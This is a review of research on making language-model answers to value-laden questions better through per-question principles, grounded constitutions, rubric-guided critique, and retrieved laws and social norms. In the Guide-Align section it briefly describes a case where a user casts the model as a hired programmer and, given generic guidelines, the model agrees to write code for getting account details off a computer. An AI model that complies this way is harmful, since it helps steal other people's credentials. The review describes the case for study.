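Psychologists can't write new guidance for every post. In *SPRI* (short for "situated principles"), Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a model write principles for each question as it arrived. The method has two stages.

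1. The base model reads the question and drafts principles for answering it, with the option of seeing an example first. A critic comments on the principles and scores their usefulness from 1 to 5. If the score is below 4, the base model revises the principles using the comments. This can happen up to four times.
2. The base model answers the question with the finished principles in its prompt. The critic comments on the answer and scores how well it follows the principles, and the base model revises it under the same stopping rule.

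The critic in every experiment was Prometheus-2-8x7B, an open model trained to give feedback. It did not need to be stronger than the base model.

In one example, a British student has taken two school exams and has five left. They describe hair coming out in the shower, a tense jaw and so little appetite that their trousers fall down. The psychologists' guidance on responsibility has to cover both people who blame themselves unfairly and people who don't blame themselves enough. GPT-4o-mini's principles for this student cover only the relevant case. They include recognising that many people feel exam pressure and encouraging the student to separate self-worth from grades. A critic with these principles has less to work out before judging the draft.

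The model's principles also include a suggestion about "unhealthy coping mechanisms", and the final reply advises the student to try mindfulness instead. But the student mostly described physical symptoms, not ways of coping. The reply never mentions eating. A principle written for one case can contain a misreading of that case, and a critic that checks the answer against the principle will then approve the mistake.

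Zhan and colleagues tested SPRI with four base models on 30 of the Reddit posts from the RESORT study. GPT-4 scored the replies, with no human ratings. The table shows averages over the four models. In the SPRI run with an expert example, the model received one piece of the psychologists' guidance before drafting its own principles.

| Guidance | Calls to a model | Alignment with psychologists' guidance (of 10) | Empathy (of 5) |
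|---|---|---|---|
| None, single answer | 1 | 7.58 | 4.33 |
| None, repeated refinement | 6 | 7.26 | 4.19 |
| Unrelated principle, single answer | 1 | 6.14 | 3.74 |
| Unrelated principle, repeated refinement | 6 | 4.37 | 2.82 |
| SPRI, no example | 4.9 | 7.69 | 4.61 |
| SPRI, one expert example | 4.9 | 8.03 | 4.69 |
| Psychologists' guidance, single answer | 1 | 8.69 | 4.26 |
| Psychologists' guidance, repeated refinement | 6 | 8.43 | 4.34 |

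The researchers conclude that SPRI performs on par with the experts' principles, which somewhat overstates its results on alignment. With an expert example, SPRI scored 0.45 points higher than a single unguided answer but 0.66 points lower than a single answer with the psychologists' guidance. The main table makes this gap look smaller because it reports the psychologists' guidance only in its iterative form, which scored lower on alignment than the single answer for all four models. On empathy, SPRI scored higher than the psychologists' guidance in either form.

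Most of the gain in alignment (0.33 of 0.45 points) appeared only when the model had seen an example from the psychologists' guidance. The alignment score measures agreement with that guidance, so this part of the gain probably came from the information in the example. Most of the gain in empathy (0.28 of 0.35 points) appeared even in the run without the example. The model's only outside guidance in that run was the critic's comments, so thinking about what the particular writer needed may have helped.

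It is unclear whether critique and revision contributed to this. The study has no scores for first answers written with the finished principles, before any revision, so it can't show what the second stage adds. Judging by the number of calls, that stage may often add nothing. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 4.3 calls per reply with the expert example. If the count includes the critic's calls, a reply whose principles and text both pass at the first attempt takes four, so the model rarely revised anything.

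The study also doesn't compare specific principles with general ones. Its six unrelated principles are specific, but they are about other subjects, such as sex education in American schools and the polite way to greet a client from Saudi Arabia, so they show the harm done by an irrelevant principle. GPT-4o-mini's alignment score fell from 7.90 with no principle to 5.67 with an unrelated one, and to 2.13 after it repeatedly refined its reply to suit an unrelated one. The nearest thing to a general principle is the request in the unguided prompts to help the writer reappraise the situation.

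GPT-4's scores also call for some caution, because in the RESORT study it agreed with the psychologists less than they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists was 0.21 for alignment and 0.31 for empathy, while the psychologists' agreement with one another was 0.45 and 0.40. A psychologist might not notice the difference of 0.28 points in empathy, let alone the person who wrote the post.

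SPRI also produced good training data. The researchers had Llama-3-70B answer two sets of everyday questions by several methods, then fine-tuned six smaller models on the answers to each set. They tested these models on TruthfulQA, a factual rather than ethical test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Averaged over the twelve runs, the models scored 52.8% after training on plain answers, 53.9% with either unrelated principles or self-critique without principles, and 56.5% with SPRI. SPRI's separate critic could account for part of its advantage over self-critique. Fine-tuning did not always help, and one Mistral model scored 66.1% before it and at most 58.0% after it.

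SPRI's results fit the idea that principles written for a specific case improve answers, but they can't show that such principles improve critiques. The generator and the critic always had the same principles, so the gain could have come from either one's use of them.

### Principles drawn from people's reasons

Specific principles can be inferred from the choices people make between answers. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, has a model guess which principles would explain those choices. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell and colleagues argue that choices alone are too ambiguous for this. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English, and the other politely asks what the two odd words mean. The second is longer and more detailed, so a model might infer that people like detail. But the annotator who preferred it wrote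 that the first answer sounded snarky and dismissive, and gave that as the reason.

Grounded Constitutional AI combines the reasons people give for their choices with people's general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more principles. The method groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group as a single principle. For principles drawn from reasons, the method favours those that predict people's choices accurately, and for principles drawn from general statements, it favours those that summarise groups of closely agreeing principles. The final constitution has five principles from each source.

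The general statements were included because people comparing ordinary answers seldom mention serious harms. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons but in 11.5% of the general statements, and safety in 2.5% and 10.7%. A constitution built only from reactions to existing answers would therefore contain little about the faults that matter most in value-laden ones. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI produced a constitution from the same annotators' choices, and all ten of its principles are about being clear, detailed, polite or helpful.

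In the human evaluation, 51 people compared the two constitutions. For governing AI in the United States, 40 preferred the grounded one and 10 the other, with one tie. On moral grounding, they favored the grounded one 43 to 2. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time without knowing which list they came from. In these ratings, the grounded principles had no advantage and scored slightly lower on fairness. People apparently valued the range of the grounded list more than the wording of any principle in it. Neither group saw an answer written or revised with the constitutions.

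The researchers themselves examined answers from two Mistral-7B models, one trained on each constitution through critique and revision followed by a judge's choices between answers. They gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harm and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37% from the other. The model trained on the grounded constitution also redirected the user or tried to reduce harm in 75% of answers, compared with 37% for the other. The researchers chose not to show these answers to crowdworkers because many of the prompts were toxic, so no independent reader confirmed the difference.

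The grounded constitution's ethical principles are quite general, so greater specificity can't explain this result. One principle, for example, is to act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards. The other constitution's principles about paragraphs and structure are easier to check, but they have little to do with the dangers in the prompts. Relevance to the prompts seems to have mattered more than specificity. The study can't show whether the principles helped by improving the critiques or by supplying extra information, because they shaped both the critiques and the judge's choices, and the study didn't test a model that simply received them in its first prompt.

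The general wording had limits. On BBQ questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell, the model trained to act without bias was correct 7.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the model trained on principles about clarity and detail. Neither constitution covers how to answer questions that the facts don't settle, and the training prompts were designed to provoke harm, so the models had little chance to learn this. A developer could have included a principle in the first prompt that identified the fault, such as "say that you cannot tell when the text does not identify the person."

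## Rubrics as the critic's standard

A rubric breaks a standard into criteria that a critic can check one at a time. Two critics could disagree about whether a draft follows the principle "be fair to everyone involved", but they are less likely to disagree about whether it meets a criterion such as "mentions what the colleague could lose". Each criterion usually carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault, and an answer needs revision if its total is below a pass mark.

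Suppose a user believes that a colleague, a single mother who has been kind to them, is claiming expenses for client dinners that never took place. The user asks whether to report her. The draft answers that reporting her is the only honest thing to do. It adds that she may lose her job, but that the user could lose theirs too by keeping quiet. A critic checks the draft against five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Draft | Revision |
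|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions what a report could cost the colleague | 2 | yes | yes |
| Mentions the risks to the user | 2 | yes | no |
| Suggests checking for an innocent explanation | 3 | no | yes |
| Offers a step short of a formal report | 3 | no | yes |
| Presents one choice as the only decent one | −3 | yes | no |

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula for the score, which adds up the points for every criterion that applies and divides by the total of the positive points. The draft scores (2 + 2 − 3) / 10 = 0.1. The critic turns the three failures into instructions to suggest how the user could check the facts, add something to try before a formal report, and remove the claim that only one choice is honest. The revision advises the user to make sure the dinners didn't happen, then perhaps to tell the colleague what they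 have noticed. It also calls a formal report a reasonable choice, though the colleague could lose her job. The revision scores (2 + 3 + 3) / 10 = 0.8.

The revision lost the warning about the user's own position because the critic listed only the failures and the reviser had no instruction to keep what was already good. The loop would stop here if the pass mark were 0.7, but at 0.9 it would continue, and the critic's next feedback would include restoring the warning.

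Each criterion should also cover only one thing. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for yes-or-no checks requires the judge to fail a criterion if any required part of it is missing, so a criterion that combined the first and fourth rows would give the draft no credit for mentioning the colleague's job. Checking each criterion in a separate call also seems better. When the researchers had judges check a whole rubric at once, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and a 3-billion-parameter judge became more likely to pass criteria. If a judge passes a criterion that the draft fails, the reviser gets no instruction to fix the fault. However, accuracy was measured against the majority verdict of three larger models, not human judgments.

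### Rubric feedback compared with general feedback

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training models to write, but it also tested rubrics as feedback for six existing models without training them. The requests came from WritingBench and range from academic papers to advertisements, and most are not about ethics. A model drafted an answer, received an assessment against a rubric written for that request, and revised. It stopped when the score reached 0.9 or after four revisions, and returned its highest-scoring version. WritingBench's own evaluator, which does not use those rubrics, then scored the result from 0 to 1. The table shows the three models for which the paper gives detailed scores. The unrevised scores come from the paper's main results.

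| Writer | No revision | Human-curated rubrics | Rubrics from Kimi-K2 | Rubrics from RubricGen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.864 |

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, RubricGen-4B, to write rubrics. Its rubrics were at least as useful as the human-curated ones for all three writers. The researchers also compared rubric feedback with holistic feedback (general comments without a rubric). They plot the results of that comparison but don't print the scores, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

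DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.840 with rubrics it had written itself, about the same as with the human-curated ones, so the rubric did not have to come from a more knowledgeable source. A model may benefit from spelling out what a request requires before judging its draft. But the test had no direct-revision arm, so the model might have gained as much from several attempts without a rubric.

The test also lacks a control for information, since none of the six writers received the rubric in its first prompt. Writer-R1-4B, which the researchers trained themselves, received a rubric from RubricGen-4B along with the request. It answered once and scored 0.863, nearly the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored after revision. Training accounts for some of that score, but the result weakens the assumption that a rubric works best when a critic uses it.

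*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the written critique, but it used mathematics and reasoning questions and did not test holistic feedback for comparison. One model writes a rubric for each question and draft. A second model takes one criterion at a time, scores the draft from 0 to 5, gives a reason, suggests a specific edit and rewrites the answer. GPT-5 judged the rewrite better in 73.2% of cases and worse in 6.7%.

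To find out which steps mattered, the researchers trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with some of the steps left out. They gave every version the same criterion.

| What the model writes | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and rewrite | 73.5% |
| No reason | 60.5% |
| No suggestion | 61.6% |
| Rewrite only | 62.4% |

The full critique added 11 percentage points to what the model achieved with the criterion alone, so information in the rubric can't explain that difference. Surprisingly, a critique that gave only a reason or only an edit was no better than no critique. A reason alone may not make clear what to change, and an edit alone may be a guess, but the study doesn't test either explanation. GPT-5 judged the results and also wrote the rubrics, critiques and rewrites on which Du and colleagues trained these models. The version trained on full critiques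 may therefore have learned more of GPT-5's preferences and scored higher for matching them.

In the third comparison, people did the revising. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 48 students revised short essays on whether students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. These are questions of value, but the rubric covered content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, not moral reasoning. One group received an overall score and a general comment from GPT-4.1. Another saw a score for each criterion of the rubric, with descriptions of the levels. The third used iRULER, an interactive version of the rubric. They could click on a level to see why the essay had or hadn't reached it and to get edits aimed at that level. All three groups could get suggested revisions, but the first two had to ask for them in a chat box.

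| Feedback | Gain, judge giving an overall score | Gain, judge using the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General comment | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Rubric to read | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Interactive rubric | 26.7 | 30.8 |

The gains are on a 100-point scale. The interactive rubric clearly outperformed the general comment on both measures. The most direct comparison of holistic and rubric feedback is between the general comment and the rubric that participants could only read, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. One student who had the read-only rubric complained that phrases like "loose organization" were still very general. A critique needs to identify the sentence at fault as well as the criterion it fails.

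Two experienced English tutors scored 96 of the essays with the same rubric, without knowing which feedback the writers had received. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their total scores agreed with the rubric judge's at 0.88 and with the overall judge's at 0.76. This is good evidence that the scores measure writing quality. But agreement was lowest, at 0.53, on content, the criterion most closely related to whether advice is good.

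### When the critic has seen the test

In the expenses example, the score rose from 0.1 to 0.8 largely because the critic told the reviser what the judge would look for. If a benchmark used those five criteria to score answers, the rise would show little more than that the reviser can follow instructions. This problem is called rubric leakage. It occurs when the critic reads the rubric later used to score the answer and passes on its contents through feedback.

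Using the same rubric to guide the critic and grade the revisions is reasonable when the rubric states real requirements, such as a hospital's rules for its chatbot, because those rules will also apply to the next patient's question. The experiment then needs only an information control. This reasoning does not extend to a benchmark rubric written for one test question, because nobody will have such a rubric when a user asks something new.

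CriticGen's main result is the clearest example of this problem. The model rewrites an answer to satisfy one criterion, and GPT-5 then scores the draft and the rewrite on that criterion. The rubrics averaged 8.4 criteria per answer, so a rewrite could improve on its target criterion and get worse on all the others without affecting the result. Two people with experience of rubric design rated the rubrics as more relevant than a fixed checklist (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5), but no person rated the answers.

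In iRULER, judging revisions with the same rubric that participants had seen may have exaggerated the rubric's benefit. The read-only rubric had an advantage of 7.6 points over the general comment when the judge used that rubric, but only 3.1 when the judge gave an overall score. A difference in scale probably doesn't explain this, because the general-comment group gained almost exactly the same on both measures. Participants with the rubric may have learned to write for it. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people.

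Zhang and colleagues designed a revision procedure that keeps the rubric away from the reviser:

1. A model answers the question without seeing the rubric.
2. A judge reads the question, answer and rubric, and picks one to three hints from a fixed list of eight. The hints are broad, such as to check factual claims, address every part of the request or fill in missing reasoning.
3. In a separate call, the judge gets the question, the answer and the chosen hints, but not the rubric, and writes specific feedback.
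4. The first model revises its answer once, using the feedback.

There are only 92 ways to choose one, two or three hints from eight, so the choice can reveal very little of what a rubric contains. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to mention a particular side effect, no hint can name it, so the judge has to come up with the side effect on its own when it writes the feedback.

The researchers tested this on 200 medical questions from RaR-Medicine and 200 scientific ones from RaR-Science, each with its own rubric. Two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and two larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, each served as judge in separate runs. GPT-OSS-120B scored the results against the rubrics. Revision raised the average score in all eight combinations of dataset, answering model and judge, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points out of 100. Qwen3-30B-A3B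 gave more useful feedback than GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison.

So rubric-guided revision can improve an answer without revealing the rubric to the reviser, at least on these questions. We don't know how this gain compares with the gain from showing the reviser the full rubric, because no arm did that. It is also unclear whether the rubric helped at all. The judges were far larger than the models they advised, and a judge that knew more medicine could have written good feedback without hints. An arm with hints chosen at random would test this. The study compared revisions only with first drafts, so a bare instruction to try again might have worked as well.

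Hiding the rubric from the model that writes the answer does not always prevent leakage. In another test on the same questions, only the judge read the full rubric, and it picked the best of several answers. Average scores rose by 7.8 points with four answers to choose from and by 17.2 with forty. However, the judge was choosing by the same criteria used to score the answers, which it would not have for a new question.

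A cleaner design would split the rubric, giving the critic some of the criteria and having the judge score the answer on the rest. In the expenses example, a critic with only the last three criteria would lead to the same revision. A judge with the first two would score that revision lower than the original answer, because it no longer mentions the risks to the user.

None of these four studies had people compare value-laden answers before and after rubric-guided revision, and no clinician checked the medical revisions. Zhao and colleagues recruited four experts, who preferred their trained writers to the original models but did not score the revisions made with rubric feedback. QA-LIGN, the training method with a fixed checklist, is closer to this report's subject, and its separate safety classifier reduces the risk of leakage, but it has no human ratings either.

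### When people weigh the criteria differently

Two people can agree on which criteria an answer meets and still score it differently, because they may weight the criteria differently. Suppose a second revision of the expenses answer keeps the warning about the user's job but leaves out the informal step, a quiet word with the colleague. With the points in the table, it scores 0.7 and the first revision scores 0.8. If another reader gave 4 points to the user's own risks and 1 to the informal step, and left the rest unchanged, the first revision would score 0.6 and the second 0.9.

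Some readers disagree about whether a criterion should add or subtract points, not just how many. One reader thinks speaking privately to a struggling colleague gives her a chance to put things right. An auditor may think it gives her time to destroy the receipts, and would subtract 3 points where the table adds 3. Averaging the two scores gives zero, so the critic would ignore the criterion on which these readers differ most.

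Weights can also arise by accident. In Writer-R1, a model describes between five and eight levels of performance for each criterion, and each level is worth two points. A criterion with eight levels is worth up to 16 points and one with five is worth up to 10, so the first counts 1.6 times as much in the total. This matters little for an advertisement, but in a rubric for advice it could make loyalty count for more than honesty only because the model described loyalty in finer steps.

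Adding up points also lets strengths make up for a serious fault. An answer could meet all four positive criteria and then suggest that the user demand a share of the money for keeping quiet. Even if the rubric subtracted 3 points for blackmail, the answer would score 0.7 and could pass. A developer can avoid this by making some faults disqualifying, but people will disagree about which ones.

One response is to let users set the criteria. Six people used iRULER's rubric editor to write a rubric, apply it to a text and then change the rubric or the text. They went back to revise about twice on average. One realised that their criterion for organisation also covered grammar, and wanted to narrow it. The six participants' texts gained 10.5 points between the first and last versions, but the rubrics had also changed, so the texts may not have improved that much. The more useful finding is that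 people often discover what they want from a rubric only when they see it applied. Someone asking for advice about a colleague is unlikely to write and test a rubric first.

A developer could instead score each answer under several sets of weights and have the critic require only changes that raise the score under all of them. On contested points, the critic could ask the reviser to set out the disagreement, but asking for that also takes a moral position. The last criterion in the expenses rubric takes 3 points from any answer that presents one choice as the only decent one. A reader who thinks reporting fraud is clearly a duty would say the draft lost those points for giving the correct answer.

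## Retrieved guidelines and social norms

A rubric for one question is of little use for the next, but a law or social norm can apply to thousands of questions. A developer can collect these rules in a library and have a program retrieve the relevant ones for each request. Suppose a user in Beijing asks what to give guests at a Saint Patrick's Day party, and the model's draft answer includes green hats. In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, so a library of Chinese customs could help the user avoid embarrassment.

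Retrieval takes three steps:

1. The developer divides the library into short entries, such as one law or one custom each. A model converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. When a request arrives, the model converts it into a vector as well, and the retriever selects the entries with the closest vectors.
3. The program inserts the selected entries into a prompt.

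The retrieved entries can go in the generator's prompt, so that the first draft avoids green hats, or in the critic's prompt, so that the reviser replaces them. Most published systems give the entries to the generator. Comparing their answers with plain drafts therefore measures the effect of added information (B − A), not the effect of critique.

### A library of laws and moral rules

*Align on the Fly* (2023) introduced a library of 957,778 rules, all but about 4,000 of them Chinese laws and regulations. The other rules came from school textbooks on morality, the guidelines of 57 companies and associations, and NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which people had labelled behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected. The NormBank rules were GPT-4's explanations of why each behaviour deserved its label. When a legal question named a province, the retriever searched only national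 laws and that province's laws.

Fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions with and without the retrieved rules. GPT-4 had written two of the five question sets from rules in the library, so for these sets the researchers could also supply the exact rules behind each question. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | Retrieved rules | Exact rules | Models that did worse with retrieved rules |
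|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law exam | +3.3 | not tested | 2 of 15 |
| Law, written from the library | +8.3 | +10.7 | 0 of 15 |
| School morality | +0.6 | not tested | 6 of 15 |
| Everyday social norms | +3.7 | not tested | 2 of 15 |
| Professional morality, written from the library | +3.2 | +4.4 | 0 of 15 |

Retrieval helped most with legal questions written from the library, where the retriever could find the rule containing the answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.7% on these questions, but only from 57.2% to 62.3% on the law exam, which also required more reasoning. Accuracy on school morality hardly improved, presumably because the models already knew rules such as helping people in difficulty. The gain on everyday norms is harder to interpret because the rules and questions both came from NormBank, so the rules may have taught the models how its annotators used the three labels.

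Retrieving more text did not always raise scores. On the legal questions written from the library, the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 scored 79.3% with no rules, 84.2% with up to 1,000 units of retrieved text, and 82.5% with up to 1,500. XuanYuan-70B peaked at 94.2% and lost less than a percentage point at 2,000. The researchers suspect that the extra text was less relevant, since the retriever adds the closest matches first. People screened the questions GPT-4 had written but did not rate any answers.

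### Guidelines written by a safety-trained model

Legal codes don't cover most of the ways a chatbot's advice can go wrong. *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Guide-Align, a system in which a safety-trained model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote the library of guidelines. The model read about 153,000 requests, two-thirds of them related to safety. It judged whether each request was unsafe or could provoke an unsafe reply, then wrote about five guidelines for answering it. One request came from a person who had lost their job, home and partner and wanted to turn their life around by committing a crime. The guidelines were to discourage crime, suggest constructive solutions such as professional help, avoid enabling criminal behaviour and point to relevant resources.

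After the researchers removed near-duplicates, the library held 33,000 guidelines. They trained a small retriever to match requests with guidelines, and the generator received up to six guidelines before it answered.

A classifier judged answers to 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. With guidelines, the share of harmless answers rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Vicuna, a model without safety training (about 33 fewer harmful answers), and from 97.6% to 99.7% for GPT-4 (about 20 fewer). GPT-4 also compared GPT-3.5-turbo's answers with and without guidelines on a broader set of questions. The guided answers won 106 comparisons, tied 40 and lost 60, but on questions about helpfulness they won 19 and lost 23.

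The library's advantage was that it saved computation. Vicuna's answers were about as good when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote new guidelines for each request (retrieved guidelines won 93 comparisons and lost 92), but writing them took about 26 times as much processing.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether retrieval could make up for a model's failure to recognise harmful requests. On the 939 requests, the retriever found a safety guideline among its top three 94.7% of the time, whereas Vicuna recognised only 39.0% as harmful. A model that doesn't recognise a harmful request is unlikely to criticise its own answer to it. However, every request called for a safety guideline, so a retriever that always returned one would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often the retriever returns safety guidelines for harmless requests.

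The wrong guidelines can lead a model to agree to a request it would otherwise refuse. In one example, a user tells the model that it is a programmer they have hired, and asks for code to get the account details on a computer. Without guidelines, the model refuses. With guidelines to be engaging, attempt computer tasks and write code, which are reasonable for other requests, it agrees to help. With guidelines to check first whether a request is ethical, it refuses.

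### Scoring whether an answer mentions a norm

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores answers by their match to a particular guideline. Its benchmark has 2,342 questions based on customs and laws from 50 countries. GPT-4-turbo proposed the guidelines, which then went through other checks, including review by people from different countries.

To score an answer, a judge lists the set of norms it mentions, M, and compares them with the question's reference guidelines, K:

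coverage = |M ∩ K| / |K|

faithfulness = |M ∩ K| / |M|

Coverage is the share of the reference guidelines that the answer mentions, and faithfulness is the share of the norms mentioned in the answer that are in the reference. Suppose an answer about the Beijing party warns against green hats and, correctly, against clocks, but the reference mentions only the hats. Coverage is 1 and faithfulness is 0.5. A separate factuality score gives credit for the warning about clocks if a model with web search can verify it.

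If the generator's prompt contains the reference guideline, the answer can reach full coverage by repeating one sentence. This is the simplest form of rubric leakage, and it makes the score weak evidence of whether the rest of the answer follows the guideline. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results with different kinds of help.

| Help in the prompt | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right type of response |
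|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| Reminder about regional differences, system prompt | 0.420 | 0.163 | 0.648 | 0.277 |
| The same kind of reminder, user's prompt | 0.321 | 0.130 | 0.615 | 0.282 |
| Retrieved guidelines | 0.407 | 0.168 | 0.653 | 0.288 |
| Exact reference guidelines | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |

Giving GPT-4-turbo the exact guidelines in its prompt raised coverage by a third and more than doubled faithfulness. But coverage was still only 0.507, so the model often left out a guideline it had been given, even though including it takes little skill. Factuality fell, perhaps because local customs are harder to verify online.

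Retrieved guidelines did no better than a general reminder in the system prompt. GPT-4-turbo had proposed the guidelines itself, so it had probably already learned many of them, and a reminder to use them was probably more useful than the information. But the reminder in the user's prompt lowered coverage, so small differences in this table may reflect the wording or position of the added text.

People from nine countries judged a model that Yin and colleagues had trained on such guidelines, and it won 18 to 20 percentage points more often than GPT-4o on helpfulness and harmlessness. These raters did not judge GPT-4-turbo's answers with retrieved or exact guidelines, so we can't tell from their preferences whether the higher coverage made those answers better.

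### Norms generated for each scenario

A library may not contain a norm that applies to the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to state the norms that apply to a scenario. The training examples show someone who is about to act, has followed the norm or has broken it. The model learns to state the norm instead of judging the person. A separate model then reads up to three of these norms before answering.

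The researchers tested this on 483 cultural questions from SafeWorld, with Qwen3.5-4B writing the answers. They changed the definition of coverage to the share of answers with at least one matching norm, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Help before answering | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| The answering model's own reasoning | 57.6% | 37.7% |
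| Norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Norms retrieved by meaning | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| Norms from Qwen3.5-4B, no extra training | 75.4% | 47.3% |
| Norms from Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from the trained 9B model | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |

The trained model raised coverage by 24.4 points. But Qwen3.5-4B gained 23.0 points by stating the norms in one call and reading them in the next, with no library, larger model or extra training. It already had most of the knowledge it needed. Asking a model to list norms evidently leads it to mention them, which raises coverage. Training contributed more to faithfulness than to coverage.

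The instructions to the norm generator may also have helped. For 291 of the 483 questions, the instructions state that the conduct in the scenario violates a norm. The user planning the party would not have known this, since they needed to ask.

Retrieval from a library did slightly worse than no help on one benchmark and much worse on a second. The second, *CultureBank* (2024), pairs customs described by online communities with questions from people seeking advice, and a judge checks whether each answer contains the custom. With no help, 81.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained the custom, compared with 45.3% or 50.1% with retrieval, depending on the retriever.

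The library held only 2,016 statements, based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, so the three it supplied must often have had little to do with the question. The result is therefore a rough test of irrelevant retrieval. The model may have written about the supplied norms instead of the relevant one. Its high score without help may come from listing many norms. Only 17.2% of the norms in those answers matched the reference, but an answer that lists a dozen has a good chance of including the right one.

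Two people scored answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. They found a matching norm in 51% of the plain answers and 73% of those written with the trained generator's norms. The untrained 9B generator did about as well, at 75%, when given three examples. These ratings support the judge's scores, but both measure whether an answer contains a matching norm, and the annotators did not say which answer they would rather receive. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice on sunscreen, and the added norm leads the model to recommend culturally appropriate clothing as well. A resident may find this patronising, even if a tourist might be grateful for it.

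### Whether people notice the added knowledge

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini model cultural information from a library or a web search before it wrote, and asked people about its answers. Search improved the model's scores on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social norms. On questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. Without search, the model named Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, but the right answer was "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

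The model then wrote stories set in ten countries, with half of the stories based on questions about social norms. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4. Neither the library nor the search made a significant difference. Some stories became more specific, and one set in Mexico gained named dishes and games. But after a search, the model sometimes summarised what the story should contain instead of writing it, and raters marked this down.

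People might value the information more in advice about the Beijing party than in a story. Still, the raters knew their own culture and a list of correct details did not impress them, so a gain in factual knowledge does not necessarily mean a gain in quality.

Search also made the model more likely to stereotype. In one question, the model had to identify the nationality of someone described only as "a fighter", choosing from four countries or a question mark for "unsure". The only acceptable answer was the question mark. Gemini chose the stereotyped country considerably more often with search than without it, probably because web pages repeat stereotypes as facts.

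### How retrieved norms fail

A retriever matches entries by topic and doesn't check whether they are true. To show why regional detail matters, Yin and colleagues write that Indian national law prohibits the slaughter of cows but some states, such as West Bengal, allow it. India had no national ban when they wrote this, because the constitution encourages prohibition but leaves the law to the states. If that sentence were in a library, an assistant could retrieve the claim about national law and give a butcher in West Bengal false legal advice.

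Outdated rules cause similar trouble. A main argument for Align on the Fly was that replacing a law in a library is much easier than retraining a model, but someone still has to replace it. If the old version stays, its vector will be close to the new version's, and the retriever may return both. Customs are harder to keep current because no government publishes a date when they lapse.

An entry can also be correct but not apply. Even if guests in a country bring sweets, for example, they shouldn't necessarily bring them to a funeral. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that some retrieved texts were about the right country but the wrong situation, and others were about the right situation but the wrong country. Having the model check each text for relevance helped only somewhat.

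Conflicts between norms are harder, because each entry may be correct. Suppose a nurse asks whether to tell a patient about a terminal diagnosis. Local custom is to tell the family first, while the hospital's rules give the patient the right to know. A retriever can return both entries but can't determine which to follow. If the assistant treats the custom as an obligation, it takes a moral position on the user's behalf. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no explicit way to resolve such conflicts, and they warn that a widespread custom may be discriminatory or unsuitable for the person asking.

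Finally, a model can recite a norm without applying it. It might explain what a green hat implies in China and then recommend handing out green hats at the door. This answer would get a full score for coverage. SafeWorld's score for response type comes closer to detecting the problem, since it measures whether the answer responds in the way the question requires, whether by giving a warning, comparing several regions, declining or simply helping. Even with the exact guidelines in its prompt, GPT-4-turbo gave the right type of response only 33% of the time.

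### When to credit the critic

Retrieving information helps when the user needs a rule that the model doesn't know. For example, a model that doesn't know a country's legal drinking age can't work it out by reflection, and a visitor who relies on a wrong guess could be fined. A critic that looks up the age and corrects the draft helps the user, but the improvement shouldn't be credited to its critique if the model would have given the right age when drafting with the same information.

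A critic could add something when, for example, an informed draft states the norm and then violates it. The critic can point out the contradiction, but coverage won't rise because the draft already mentions the norm. The reviser also has to act on the objection, which models often fail to do even with good feedback.

The other case is a norm that the retriever can find only from the draft. A search based on the request for party gifts might return entries on alcohol and noise. Once the draft mentions green hats, searching with it is much more likely to find the right entry. Searching after drafting would also keep irrelevant customs out of the first prompt, which seems worthwhile given how badly retrieval did on CultureBank. But any improvement in the revision might come from the entry alone, so a fair test would give the same entry to a reviser that gets no critique.

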